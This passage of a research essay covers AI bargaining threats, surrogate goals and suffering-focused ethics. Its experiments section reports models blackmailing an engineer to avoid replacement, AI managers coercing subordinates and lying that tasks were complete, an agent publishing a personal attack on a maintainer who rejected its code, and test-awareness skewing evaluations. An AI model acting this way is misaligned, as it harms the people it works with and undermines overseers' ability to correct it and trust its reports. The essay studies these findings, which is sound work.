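The guarantee can't be made stronger in general. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when the players' interests partly conflict, there are always some beliefs under which they get no more than the guaranteed minimum. Their proof also assumes that all players know each other's payoffs, so it doesn't cover a builder that is unsure how much the caretaker worries about digital minds.

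### When the two sides know different things

Private information also makes surrogate goals harder to design. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the target may think the surrogate is the better thing to threaten, while the threatener knows a reason to prefer threatening the original goal. The target can allow for this by making the surrogate easier to attack, but then it also has to concede more.

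Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, calculates both effects. Let θO be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θS its payoff from doing so against the surrogate. Both are usually negative, and the target doesn't know either. The threatener picks whichever is higher. If p is the probability that it carries out the threat and T is the harm to the original goal, the surrogate saves the target, on average,

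p × T × P(θS > θO).

To estimate the cost, Baumann assumes that the two sides settle on the Nash bargaining solution. With C for the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat and α for the threat's credibility, from 0 to 1, the target pays α(T − C)/2. A surrogate that is cheaper to attack lowers C and so raises the payment. The average increase is

α × E[max(θS − θO, 0)] / 2.

In the table, the builder's cost of attacking each goal varies independently, with a standard deviation of one data centre, as in Baumann's example.

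In the last two columns, the threat is fully credible and the builder carries it out 5 percent of the time. All the figures except the percentages are measured in data centres.

| Average saving to the builder from attacking the surrogate | Chance that it picks the surrogate | Extra concession | Net gain if the harm is 40 | Net gain if the harm is 400 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
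| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 0.82 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 0.46 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.00 | −0.01 | 18.0 |

For the smaller threat, the caretaker does best with a surrogate that saves the builder about one data centre and deflects only about three-quarters of threats. For the larger one, it's worth giving up more to deflect nearly all of them. Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile for some values, but plausibly is when the threatened harm is very large, as in the threats that worry s-risk researchers.

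Baumann lists the reactions of third parties among the possible disadvantages for the threatener. Outsiders who would punish the threatener for torturing minds might not care about a pointless calculation. The threatener would then have another reason to choose the surrogate, but also a stronger incentive to make threats.

### Will the threatener believe it?

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the threatener believes that the agent has it. People usually infer what others value from their behaviour. For example, someone who looks both ways before crossing the road evidently wants to live. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal does nothing about it in ordinary life, so its behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. The agent could spend resources on the goal to convince threateners, but this would leave less for its other aims.

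Once Alice has changed, she dreads the sphere and would rather nobody knew, so she should announce the change before making it. AI developers could avoid this problem by building in the surrogate goal from the start and letting others inspect the system. If the builder still didn't believe the caretaker had this goal, it would threaten the minds, and the caretaker would respond as it would have without the goal. The outcome would then be no better or worse.

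Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, doubted that it would last, because an agent that truly cares about the sphere has a reason to protect it by adopting a second surrogate goal, or to delete the first so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its modified goals, though he admits that this may not be satisfactory. He thinks an updateless agent would avoid the problem, because it could follow a policy of taking surrogate threats seriously without changing what it values.

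Choosing a surrogate goal becomes a coordination problem when several AI systems protect the same minds. If each system adopts a different surrogate, a threatener may prefer to threaten the minds, because that puts pressure on all the systems, while threatening one surrogate affects only one. If they all share a surrogate, each may have to respond to threats that would otherwise have concerned only the others.

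### Harder bargaining once conflict is cheap

People may take more risks when they are insured. Similarly, if the caretaker's governments know that a failed negotiation will only waste some computing, they may build it to refuse more often. In the example at the start of this section, a fifth of executions still do real harm. If the extra refusals led to five times as many executions, the expected loss would be back at 5.

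Tougher bargaining would also hurt the threatener, so a builder that expected it from agents with surrogate goals would have a reason to ignore the surrogate or punish its adoption. Critics have therefore objected that SPIs look safe only because the theory starts after the players have chosen their representatives. For example, someone who knew that a lawsuit could no longer ruin them might hire a more aggressive lawyer. Defenders have replied that people might hire their usual lawyer anyway, and that it's hard to tell in advance how aggressive a lawyer will be. This reply seems weaker for AI systems, because developers can test how a system bargains before they deploy it.

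DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that could reassure the other side:

- Participation independence means that an agent demands the same whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence means that it demands the same as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent could meet the first condition without the second. It might demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most of them to use SPIs, even though it would demand only 50 percent from a rival it knew would not use one. If a rival that doesn't use SPIs would have accepted 50 percent but refuses 60, the agent's expectation has caused a conflict.

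The order of decisions may therefore matter. If the caretaker adopts its surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain, it already dreads the calculation when it makes those decisions, so it has no reason to take extra risks. If its governments fix its demands first, they do have a reason to take extra risks, because they know that the calculation is harmless.

Oesterheld has identified another gap. An SPI is better for everyone than the default way of bargaining, but a player may prefer some other option to both. For example, the caretaker's governments might rather instruct it never to yield than accept either the default or the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by finding improvements on whatever programs the players might choose, instead of on one default.

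### Which improvement should they choose?

Players may agree that they want an SPI but disagree about which one. In the desert example, the parliaments might have a second option, in which the first country gets the whole desert if both countries make unarmed demands. Both options are better than war, but each country prefers a different one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side proposes, provided it leaves no room for a further safe improvement. In many disputes any such SPI removes the worst outcome, so even the player who accepts the other's proposal gains a lot. But if both players are willing to accept the other's proposal, they still need a rule for choosing an SPI. The minimum that DiGiovanni and colleagues prove is another partial answer, since it doesn't require the players to agree on a single improvement in advance.

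Methods that make SPIs more common can also make it harder to agree on which one to use. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, allowing payments tended to make this bargaining more difficult, because players could then argue about how to divide the gains. Changing the representatives' goals, as in the desert example, tended to make it easier.

### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported testing whether language models could act as if they had a surrogate goal, by treating a threat to burn money as seriously as an equally costly threat to harm the user. The team wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount instead.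 A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
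- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step procedure hides the original threat from the model that makes the decision. If that model saw the threat, it might refuse because burning money does the user no harm.

The team sampled 20 responses per scenario and estimated the squared difference between the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat and the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate one. A value of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

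The three-step procedure had the smallest side effects overall. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without any threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4's scores. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these scores.

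These results are reasonable evidence that developers can get the intended responses from a model without much disruption. The models were already old when they appeared, and more capable ones would presumably be better at the detection and rewriting. But a more capable model could also be more likely to notice that surrogate threats are harmless, if it sees them.

The experiment covered only the target's side. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, or which goal to threaten. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer negative advertising with its own advertisements. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money is. The team also had to adjust the initial prompts because some models never gave in to any threat, while others showed poor judgement by giving in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

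### Problems the 2026 agenda leaves open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but isn't confident enough to leave it to them. Early systems or their developers might rule out SPIs by mistake. For example, a developer worried about misalignment might forbid an AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. The exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned system could try to pass off other changes as surrogate goals.

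Several questions about incentives are also unresolved. The renegotiation proofs assume that agents commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without this assumption, but the Center on Long-Term Risk has yet to check this. If one agent can commit first and announce it, the other may face different incentives. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also be wrong. An agent might bargain harder against every user of SPIs without examining their programs closely, perhaps because it fears that they could exploit it if it knew the details.

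The published version of the second renegotiation result has a more specific flaw. Its program offers the guaranteed minimum even to an agent that responds by bargaining harder, so that agent risks little by doing so. Making the offer only if the other side doesn't bargain harder appears to fix this, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed that the proof still works.

That fix would require each agent to verify how the other would have bargained in different circumstances, which is harder than checking what it will do now. Surrogate goals might avoid this, because a rival might only need to check that the goal is genuine and that the AI makes its own bargaining decisions. If so, developers would have to install the goal before they or their systems made any other bargaining commitments. It is unclear whether agents need foreknowledge independence or only participation independence. Foreknowledge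 independence is stricter and could require developers to plan for surrogate goals much earlier.

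## What do experiments show about threats made by or against current AI systems?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested language models in many situations where the models could make threats. They learned less about when models give in to threats, and very little about what a model does after its target has refused for good.

### Blackmail by models facing replacement

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. When the model faced replacement, it often threatened to expose an engineer's affair.

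The following month, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. Each model worked for an invented company that gave it a business goal, confidential information and the ability to send email. It then read messages suggesting it was under threat. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates for five of the models: 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Models often misbehaved even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

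This is extortion, and the demand is to be kept in service. But the scenario left the models few other ways to protect themselves. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a follow-up with 10 models in which giving them an outside channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73 to 1.21 percent. Most of that blackmail seems to have come from the lack of a better option, not from a wish to hurt the victim.

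The tests are good evidence that models can think of a threat and make it without anyone suggesting it. They provide little evidence about later steps, such as how often a model would expose the affair after the victim had refused, because the published rates count attempts at blackmail.

### Why later models stopped

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic thinks the earlier models misbehaved mainly because their safety training was mostly ordinary chat and didn't carry over to situations where a model uses tools.

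Anthropic tried several remedies on experimental models and measured how often the models misbehaved in three tests, one of which tested for blackmail. Training on examples in which a model resists similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement. Because these examples are quite unlike the tests, their success is better evidence that the models learned something general.

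A perfect score may still overstate the change. Anthropic declined to report full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test, according to a passage of the system card quoted on Simon Willison's blog. But familiarity with the published scenario can't explain the improvement in most of the training experiments, because Anthropic ran those on models whose pretraining ended before it released the scenario.

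Other developers' models may have improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage with four models, and found no harmful action in 48 runs. It suggests that developers' training now covers these well-known scenarios, and recommends using harder, less public ones. Only 24 of the runs involved blackmail, and even if the models blackmailed in 10 percent of such runs, there would be an 8 percent chance of seeing none in 24.

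### Threats between AI agents

The victims in those tests were human. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) examines what an AI manager does when a subordinate AI refuses a task. None of the Anthropic models tested threatened the subordinate, but all those from other developers did. Grok and Gemini also lied that the task was complete. The non-Anthropic models used more coercion as managers than as equals, though being a manager also made models more likely to suspect they were being tested.

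The difference between developers' models suggests that training strongly affects whether a model makes threats. But one developer can't remove the risk alone, because a model that never makes threats may still have to deal with one that does.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well threats work by having two AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. In one version, they told the first assistant to use coercion and gave it tools to penalize the second. In others, they told it to persuade or deceive. When told to negotiate fairly, the first assistant got its preferred time in only 2.7 percent of runs.

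| Instruction to the first assistant | Got its preferred time | No deal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercion often worked, but almost as often the users ended up with no meeting, the worst result for both. These bargaining failures cancelled most of what coercion gained, and they happened mainly when the second assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the second assistant offered a compromise, the first tended to hold out for the time it wanted. But the coercion runs were limited to eight turns instead of 12, so some of these negotiations might have succeeded with more turns.

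It is hard to tell how many of the concessions were responses to threats, because the assistants also argued their case and some made no threats despite the instruction. Across all the study's settings, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of 2,221 coercion runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four of 2,240. When Smith and colleagues had agents coerce AI reviewers into approving flawed work, the reviewers never gave the threats as a reason for approving it.

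The experiment shows what models can do when told to coerce, but not what they are inclined to do. The surrogate-goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues is similarly limited as evidence about how models yield to threats, because its prompts specified which threats to give in to.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats with much higher imagined stakes. In his Project Kahn simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

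At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Their opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of these threats (27 percent) and held steady or escalated after the rest. They might have de-escalated anyway in some of those 77 cases, so even this figure may overstate how well the threats worked.

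No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

AI systems this unwilling to concede would come close to a never-yield policy. But the models were playing characters with strong reasons to stand firm. One was a president anxious not to look weak, the other a risk-taking premier who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. A model told to protect digital minds might behave differently.

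The games also offer a little evidence on whether credibility prevents conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The content of each side's commitments seems to have mattered more than their credibility, though these are only two games.

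### After the target refuses

Most of the threats in Project Kahn's games failed, and some were bluffs. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often didn't back them up with comparable action. Claude made only 34, but its actions matched its warnings more closely.

In one game, Gemini treated GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff and chose to call it. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation turned into all-out war under a rule that occasionally makes an action more extreme than the player intended. Gemini's mistake resembles the caretaker's mistake of doubting that the builder's program would start. But GPT-5.2 was losing territory and had almost run out of time, so it attacked to avoid defeat, whereas the builder had nothing left to gain.

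*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested whether models retaliate when a partner breaks a contract. Models acting as customers and suppliers did so in 89.5 to 100 percent of the relevant games. But an agent that stops honouring a contract with a cheat also protects itself from further losses, so it doesn't have to give anything up just to hurt the other side.

The models also often broke contracts with cooperative partners. When acting as suppliers, some did so in up to 42 percent of games. An agent that breaks its word whenever it benefits from doing so might also abandon a threat once it has nothing to gain by carrying it out. If so, this unreliability would make agents less likely to carry out threats, but it would also make peaceful agreements harder to reach.

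A real incident comes closer to showing an AI system doing harm after a refusal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. According to the paper, the agent made no threat beforehand, and the maintainer could still have given in after the attack.

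None of these studies puts a model in the builder's position after a final refusal. A direct test would let the model decide whether to make a threat and have the target refuse irrevocably. The model could then keep its winnings and walk away, or give up some of them to harm the target. There would be no later rounds, so a reputation for toughness couldn't help it. Researchers could repeat the test with models that had bound themselves in advance to follow through, and compare the results. Until someone does this, experiments provide almost no basis for choosing a value for x, the chance that a threatener follows through after a refusal.

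### Spite and malicious personas

A spiteful model would be more likely to carry out its threats, and developers could create one by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises several experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. In some tests, as many as half of the responses were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the training examples instead showed users asking for insecure code for a computer security class, so the reason for writing the code seems to matter as well as the code itself.

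Less harmful material can have similar effects. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of exploiting badly designed scoring rules in harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and 15.9 percent of its answers to the original test questions were misaligned.

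The Center on Long-Term Risk studies these malicious "personas", or characters a model can adopt, because it considers them an especially worrying form of misalignment for s-risks. Its researchers helped develop a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers use a prompt that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training, then remove it afterwards. Because the prompt asks for the behaviour, the model has less reason to make it part of its general character. In experiments at Anthropic, a similar prompt reduced the spread of misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*. Prompts that resemble the training prompt can still bring the behaviour back.

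It is unclear how closely these personas correspond to spite. A model that praises dictatorship may only be imitating a villain, and might not give up anything to make another agent worse off. Taylor distinguishes spite from vengefulness, which is spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged it. Vengefulness might matter more after a target refuses a demand, if the threatener believes the refusal wronged it.

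Training in constant-sum games is a more direct way to look for spite. In such a game, the players' scores always add up to the same total, so one player gains what the other loses. A model whose goal is to score highly and a model whose goal is to make its opponent score badly will therefore play the same way, and training rewards them equally. To tell them apart, researchers need a different game, such as one in which a player can give up one point to take three from the other.

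The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful in other settings. It hadn't published the results when it wrote its 2025 review, and its list of 2026 publications doesn't include them. Taylor's agenda raises the related possibility that training a model to resist exploitation might also make it more punitive. A developer trying to build an AI that never gives in to threats could end up with one that punishes too much.

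### Attitudes to decision theory

Researchers have also asked models about problems in which other agents can predict their choices or reason as they do. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested models from several developers. Some questions had a clear right answer, while decision theorists disagree about others. Models that did better on the questions with clear answers tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. Attitudes differed considerably between models, but each model was fairly consistent across types of question.

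If more capable models continue to favor evidential over causal reasoning, they might find it easier to cooperate with others that reason like them. The trend is weaker evidence about threats, because causal and evidential agents mostly respond to them in the same way. An updateless system would be a greater concern, but a preference for evidential reasoning doesn't show that a model is updateless. A model may also act differently in a dispute than its answers to philosophical questions suggest.

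### How far do these results carry over?

Researchers developed many of these scenarios while looking for bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues warn that they designed theirs to find interesting failures and adjusted the details to the models they were testing. A high rate of misbehaviour in such a scenario therefore doesn't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Researchers may also get a low rate only because they haven't found the details that would provoke that particular model.

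Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test, but it isn't obvious whether they would behave better or worse. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. In a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues, models resorted to blackmail more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning. The researchers chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, though they note that it might still have suspected one.

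Small changes to a scenario can greatly change how a model behaves. In Project Kahn, GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne suggests that safety training had raised the model's threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, the games without a deadline would have been a very poor guide to how the model behaved in the others.

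Generalising from these models to later systems is even harder. Taylor points out that researchers can't simulate a conflict between very powerful AI systems closely enough to check whether a test predicts what would happen. More capable systems may also find agreements that current models miss, make commitments that current models can't, or hide their intentions from testers. Taylor recommends checking whether a measurement predicts behaviour in other settings and in models of different sizes, which would at least expose tests that work only in one scenario.

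Despite their limitations, the experiments show that AI models can blackmail people without being designed to. The 2025 models did so after training on human text and ordinary conversations. Training that seems unrelated to harmful behavior can also produce a harmful disposition. These findings are reasons to test later systems built with similar methods for the same problems.

The improvement in Claude models suggests that developers can make at least some threats much less common. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and even a long record of good behaviour can't show that it won't occur under untested conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

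## How much depends on giving suffering special moral weight?

Better experiments might show how often AI systems carry out threats, but not how much effort to put into preventing them. Researchers could spend the same time preventing human extinction, for example. To choose between the two, they would have to compare a future of terrible suffering with no future at all, and moral philosophers disagree about how to do that.

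### Can happiness make up for suffering?

Classical total utilitarians judge an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering. On this view, two billion happy minds can make up for the two billion in agony in the builder's data centres, if the happiness is as intense as the agony.

Many people doubt that happiness can make up for agony. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks whether we would be indifferent between giving surgery patients an anaesthetic and giving a drug that causes equally intense pleasure. Most of us would not leave patients to suffer in order to increase the pleasure of a thousand monks who are already serene. But this intuition may tell us little, because human pain may be stronger than human pleasure, in which case we have never felt a pleasure intense enough for a fair comparison.

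Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they have to conclude that an empty world would be better than one with a trillion blissful lives that each included a single pinprick. But the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that one can give suffering priority without believing that pleasure never outweighs it. The Center also describes the position of the philosopher Clark Wolf, who thinks pleasure has value of its own but can't cancel out pain.

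On a lexical view, some evils take absolute priority over all other considerations, much as the first letter of a word takes priority in a dictionary. One version sets a threshold: happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond a certain depth. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives this from principles that many people find plausible. Two of them do most of the work:

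- Some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Adding happy lives, however many, makes things worse if enough lives that aren't worth living come with them.

Suppose that some fixed number of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose also that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. It follows that the terrible lives outweigh any number of happy lives. A classical utilitarian can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the first assumption, since enough slightly bad lives add up to more suffering than any fixed number of terrible ones.

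Others think it is bad to create someone who will be miserable, but not good to create someone who will be happy. This asymmetry fits how many parents think about having children, but it is hard to state consistently. If creating a fairly happy person and creating an extremely happy person are each exactly as good as creating nobody, they should be equally good, yet creating the happier person seems better.

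Finally, enough happiness may be able to outweigh any amount of suffering, but with suffering counting for more than an equal amount of happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that bad things such as suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as good things, after allowing for his own moral uncertainty. At that rate, it would take 8 to 20 billion happy minds to make up for the builder's two billion suffering ones.

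| View | Human extinction | A mostly happy future with some executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Classical total utilitarianism | A great loss if the future would have been good | Good if happiness exceeds suffering |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much | A loss if there would have been over 10 times as much happiness as suffering | Good if there is over 10 times as much happiness as suffering |
| Lexical threshold | Better than any future with extreme suffering | Worse than extinction |
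| Strict negative utilitarianism | Better than any future with suffering | Worse than extinction |
| Asymmetry | Bad for people alive at the time, but no loss of future happy lives | Bad, because the happy lives don't make up for the miserable ones |

Preferring extinction to a bad future doesn't commit anyone to causing extinction. People can hold any of these views about outcomes and still accept a duty not to kill, or a duty to respect other people's wish for humanity to survive.

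### When would preventing threats do more good than preventing extinction?

Suppose that a good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and a future in which threats are carried out is worth −w. One project shifts one percentage point of probability from extinction to a good future, for an expected gain of 0.01. Another shifts only 0.01 percentage points from carried-out threats to a good future. The difference in value between those two outcomes is 1 + w, so the expected gain is 0.0001(1 + w). The threat project therefore does more good only if w is above 99.

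If good futures have no value, as the asymmetry implies, the extinction project has no value either, ignoring the people who would have died. The threat project is worth 0.0001w, so it is better for any positive w.

The figure of 99 holds only if the extinction project shifts 100 times as much probability as the threat project does. If it shifted only ten times as much, the threat project would be the better choice whenever w was above 9. Nobody has good estimates of either probability, so people with the same moral view could still reach opposite conclusions.

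It is easier to say how large w could be. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, that a good future devotes all its resources to good things, and that bads weigh k times as much as goods made with the same resources. If executed threats take up a share s of all resources, the future is worth

(1 − s) − ks = 1 − s(1 + k).

Even if threats took up everything, w would be no greater than k, so w could exceed 99 only if bads weighed more than 99 times as much as goods. With MacAskill's weights, w is at most 10, and the extinction project is better by a wide margin.

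However, MacAskill gives a reason to think preventing extinction is less valuable than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75 percent less. The extinction project then gains 0.0025, and the threat project is better if w is above 24. This adjustment would not apply to an extinction caused by AI systems that then kept the aliens out.

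The calculation also assumes that every future the extinction project saves is a good one. If one in 1,000 of them instead becomes a future in which threats are carried out, the break-even value of w falls only slightly, from 99 to about 90. But if w is above 999, preventing extinction does more harm than good on average, because the rare terrible futures outweigh the good ones. Terrible futures may be more common among those saved from extinction, since MacAskill expects a world that comes close to extinction to be worse coordinated than most.

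### Shah's assessment and Clifton's replies

Rohin Shah, who founded the *Alignment Newsletter*, reached a similar conclusion in a comment under the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2019 text. He thought conflict between AI systems was the most plausible route to s-risks, and the center's research agenda made sense for anyone who thinks s-risks far outweigh extinction risks. For people who think s-risks are worse than extinction but don't dwarf it, he expected other safety research to do more good. He thought an AI that simply doesn't care about humans was a more likely danger, and one that technical work could more easily prevent. In terms of the calculation above, he thought work on extinction could shift much more probability, so only a very large w would favour work on threats.

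Another reader objected that parts of the agenda matter on many moral views. For example, anyone who relies on people to supervise AI systems should want to know when those people will believe an AI's commitments. Shah replied that he still wouldn't recommend working on those parts, because other options seemed to have more impact. But he narrowed his comment to technical research and added that the agenda might be quite important for strategy.

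Jesse Clifton, the agenda's author, had already been asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals. He said that it definitely changes priorities, but that he had tried to choose research that would also be valuable to people without that focus. In a later post about the Center on Long-Term Risk's work, he went further and called making powerful AI systems more cooperative "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". He mentioned two other research agendas on cooperation that were not motivated by s-risks.

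This doesn't fully answer Shah, who doubted that the work was the best use of researchers' time, not that it had value. But a war between AI systems might kill everyone, so research that prevents such wars could also reduce the risk of extinction, which would narrow the gap. If the threat project also shifted half a percentage point of probability from extinction to good futures, it would be the better choice whenever w was above 49.

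### An argument that starts from good futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) don't assume that suffering matters most. They ask how the future could be nearly as good as possible, and they think the most likely way is through trade between groups with different values. They worry about threats because the same freedom to bargain makes extortion possible.

They calculate that if goods and bads weigh equally, spending 1 percent of all resources on the worst possible threats makes the future only 2 percentage points less valuable, one point for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm. The table applies the formula above to other weights. The last column is for a future that is otherwise only a tenth as good as it could be. In his summary for Forethought, MacAskill guesses that, leaving s-risks aside, a future in which humanity survives will be worth about 5 to 10 percent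 of the best one.

| How much more bads weigh than goods | Loss if threats use 1% of resources | Share of resources that makes an ideal future worth nothing | The same share if the rest is a tenth as good |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equally | 2 points | 50% | 9% |
| 4 times | 5 points | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 times | 11 points | 9% | 1% |
| 100 times | 101 points | 1% | 0.1% |

Executed threats could therefore quite easily cancel out a fairly mediocre future, even at the upper end of MacAskill's own range. The weights also need not come from a moral view about suffering, because, as *Convergence and Compromise* mentions, some bads may take fewer resources to make than the goods that would compensate for them. If an hour of agony took a tenth as much computing as an equally intense hour of bliss, a classical utilitarian would have to use the row for a tenfold weight.

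Threats can matter even more if value has an upper limit. Suppose that filling one star system with happy lives achieves half of the maximum possible value, and that each further system adds less and less. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a civilisation spread over the 10²² stars it could reach, with one star's worth of bad things. If we value the good and the bad separately, with the same limit for each, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −0.5, so that one star's worth of bad things halves the value of the future. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the bad makes almost no difference.

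That second method also has a strange result. Suppose a million galaxies of good things exactly balance the bad things elsewhere. Adding one happy star system would then take the future from no better than extinction to halfway to perfection. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it more plausible to value goods and bads separately, with no meaningful limit on how bad things can get. On that view, executed threats that used even a small but meaningful share of resources would probably make the future worse than extinction.

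Moorhouse and MacAskill find that a mostly great future, meaning one at least half as good as the best achievable, would still be likely despite such threats on only one kind of view. On that view, value has an upper limit, bads are subtracted from goods before the limit is applied, and bads don't weigh very heavily. On views without an upper limit, they doubt that trade would produce a mostly great future even if nobody made threats, so preventing threats would make the difference mainly on views with one.

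A future can fall short of mostly great and still be better than extinction. Threats would make it worse than extinction only if they consumed a large share of resources, or if bads counted for much more than goods, for moral or practical reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument shows that people without a suffering-focused view have reason to worry about threats, but not that threats should be their main worry, and MacAskill suspects they shouldn't be. He thinks that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than working on s-risks, although he is far from certain. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and doubts that anyone knows how to reduce s-risks reliably. Still, he and Moorhouse recommend trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

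### Does caring more about suffering invite extortion?

The builder can extort the caretaker only because the caretaker cares about digital minds. If the caretaker cared ten times as much about them relative to its data centres, it would consider the original threat as bad as losing 400 centres instead of 40. It would then give up ten centres if it thought the chance of the builder following through was above 2.5 percent, instead of above 25 percent.

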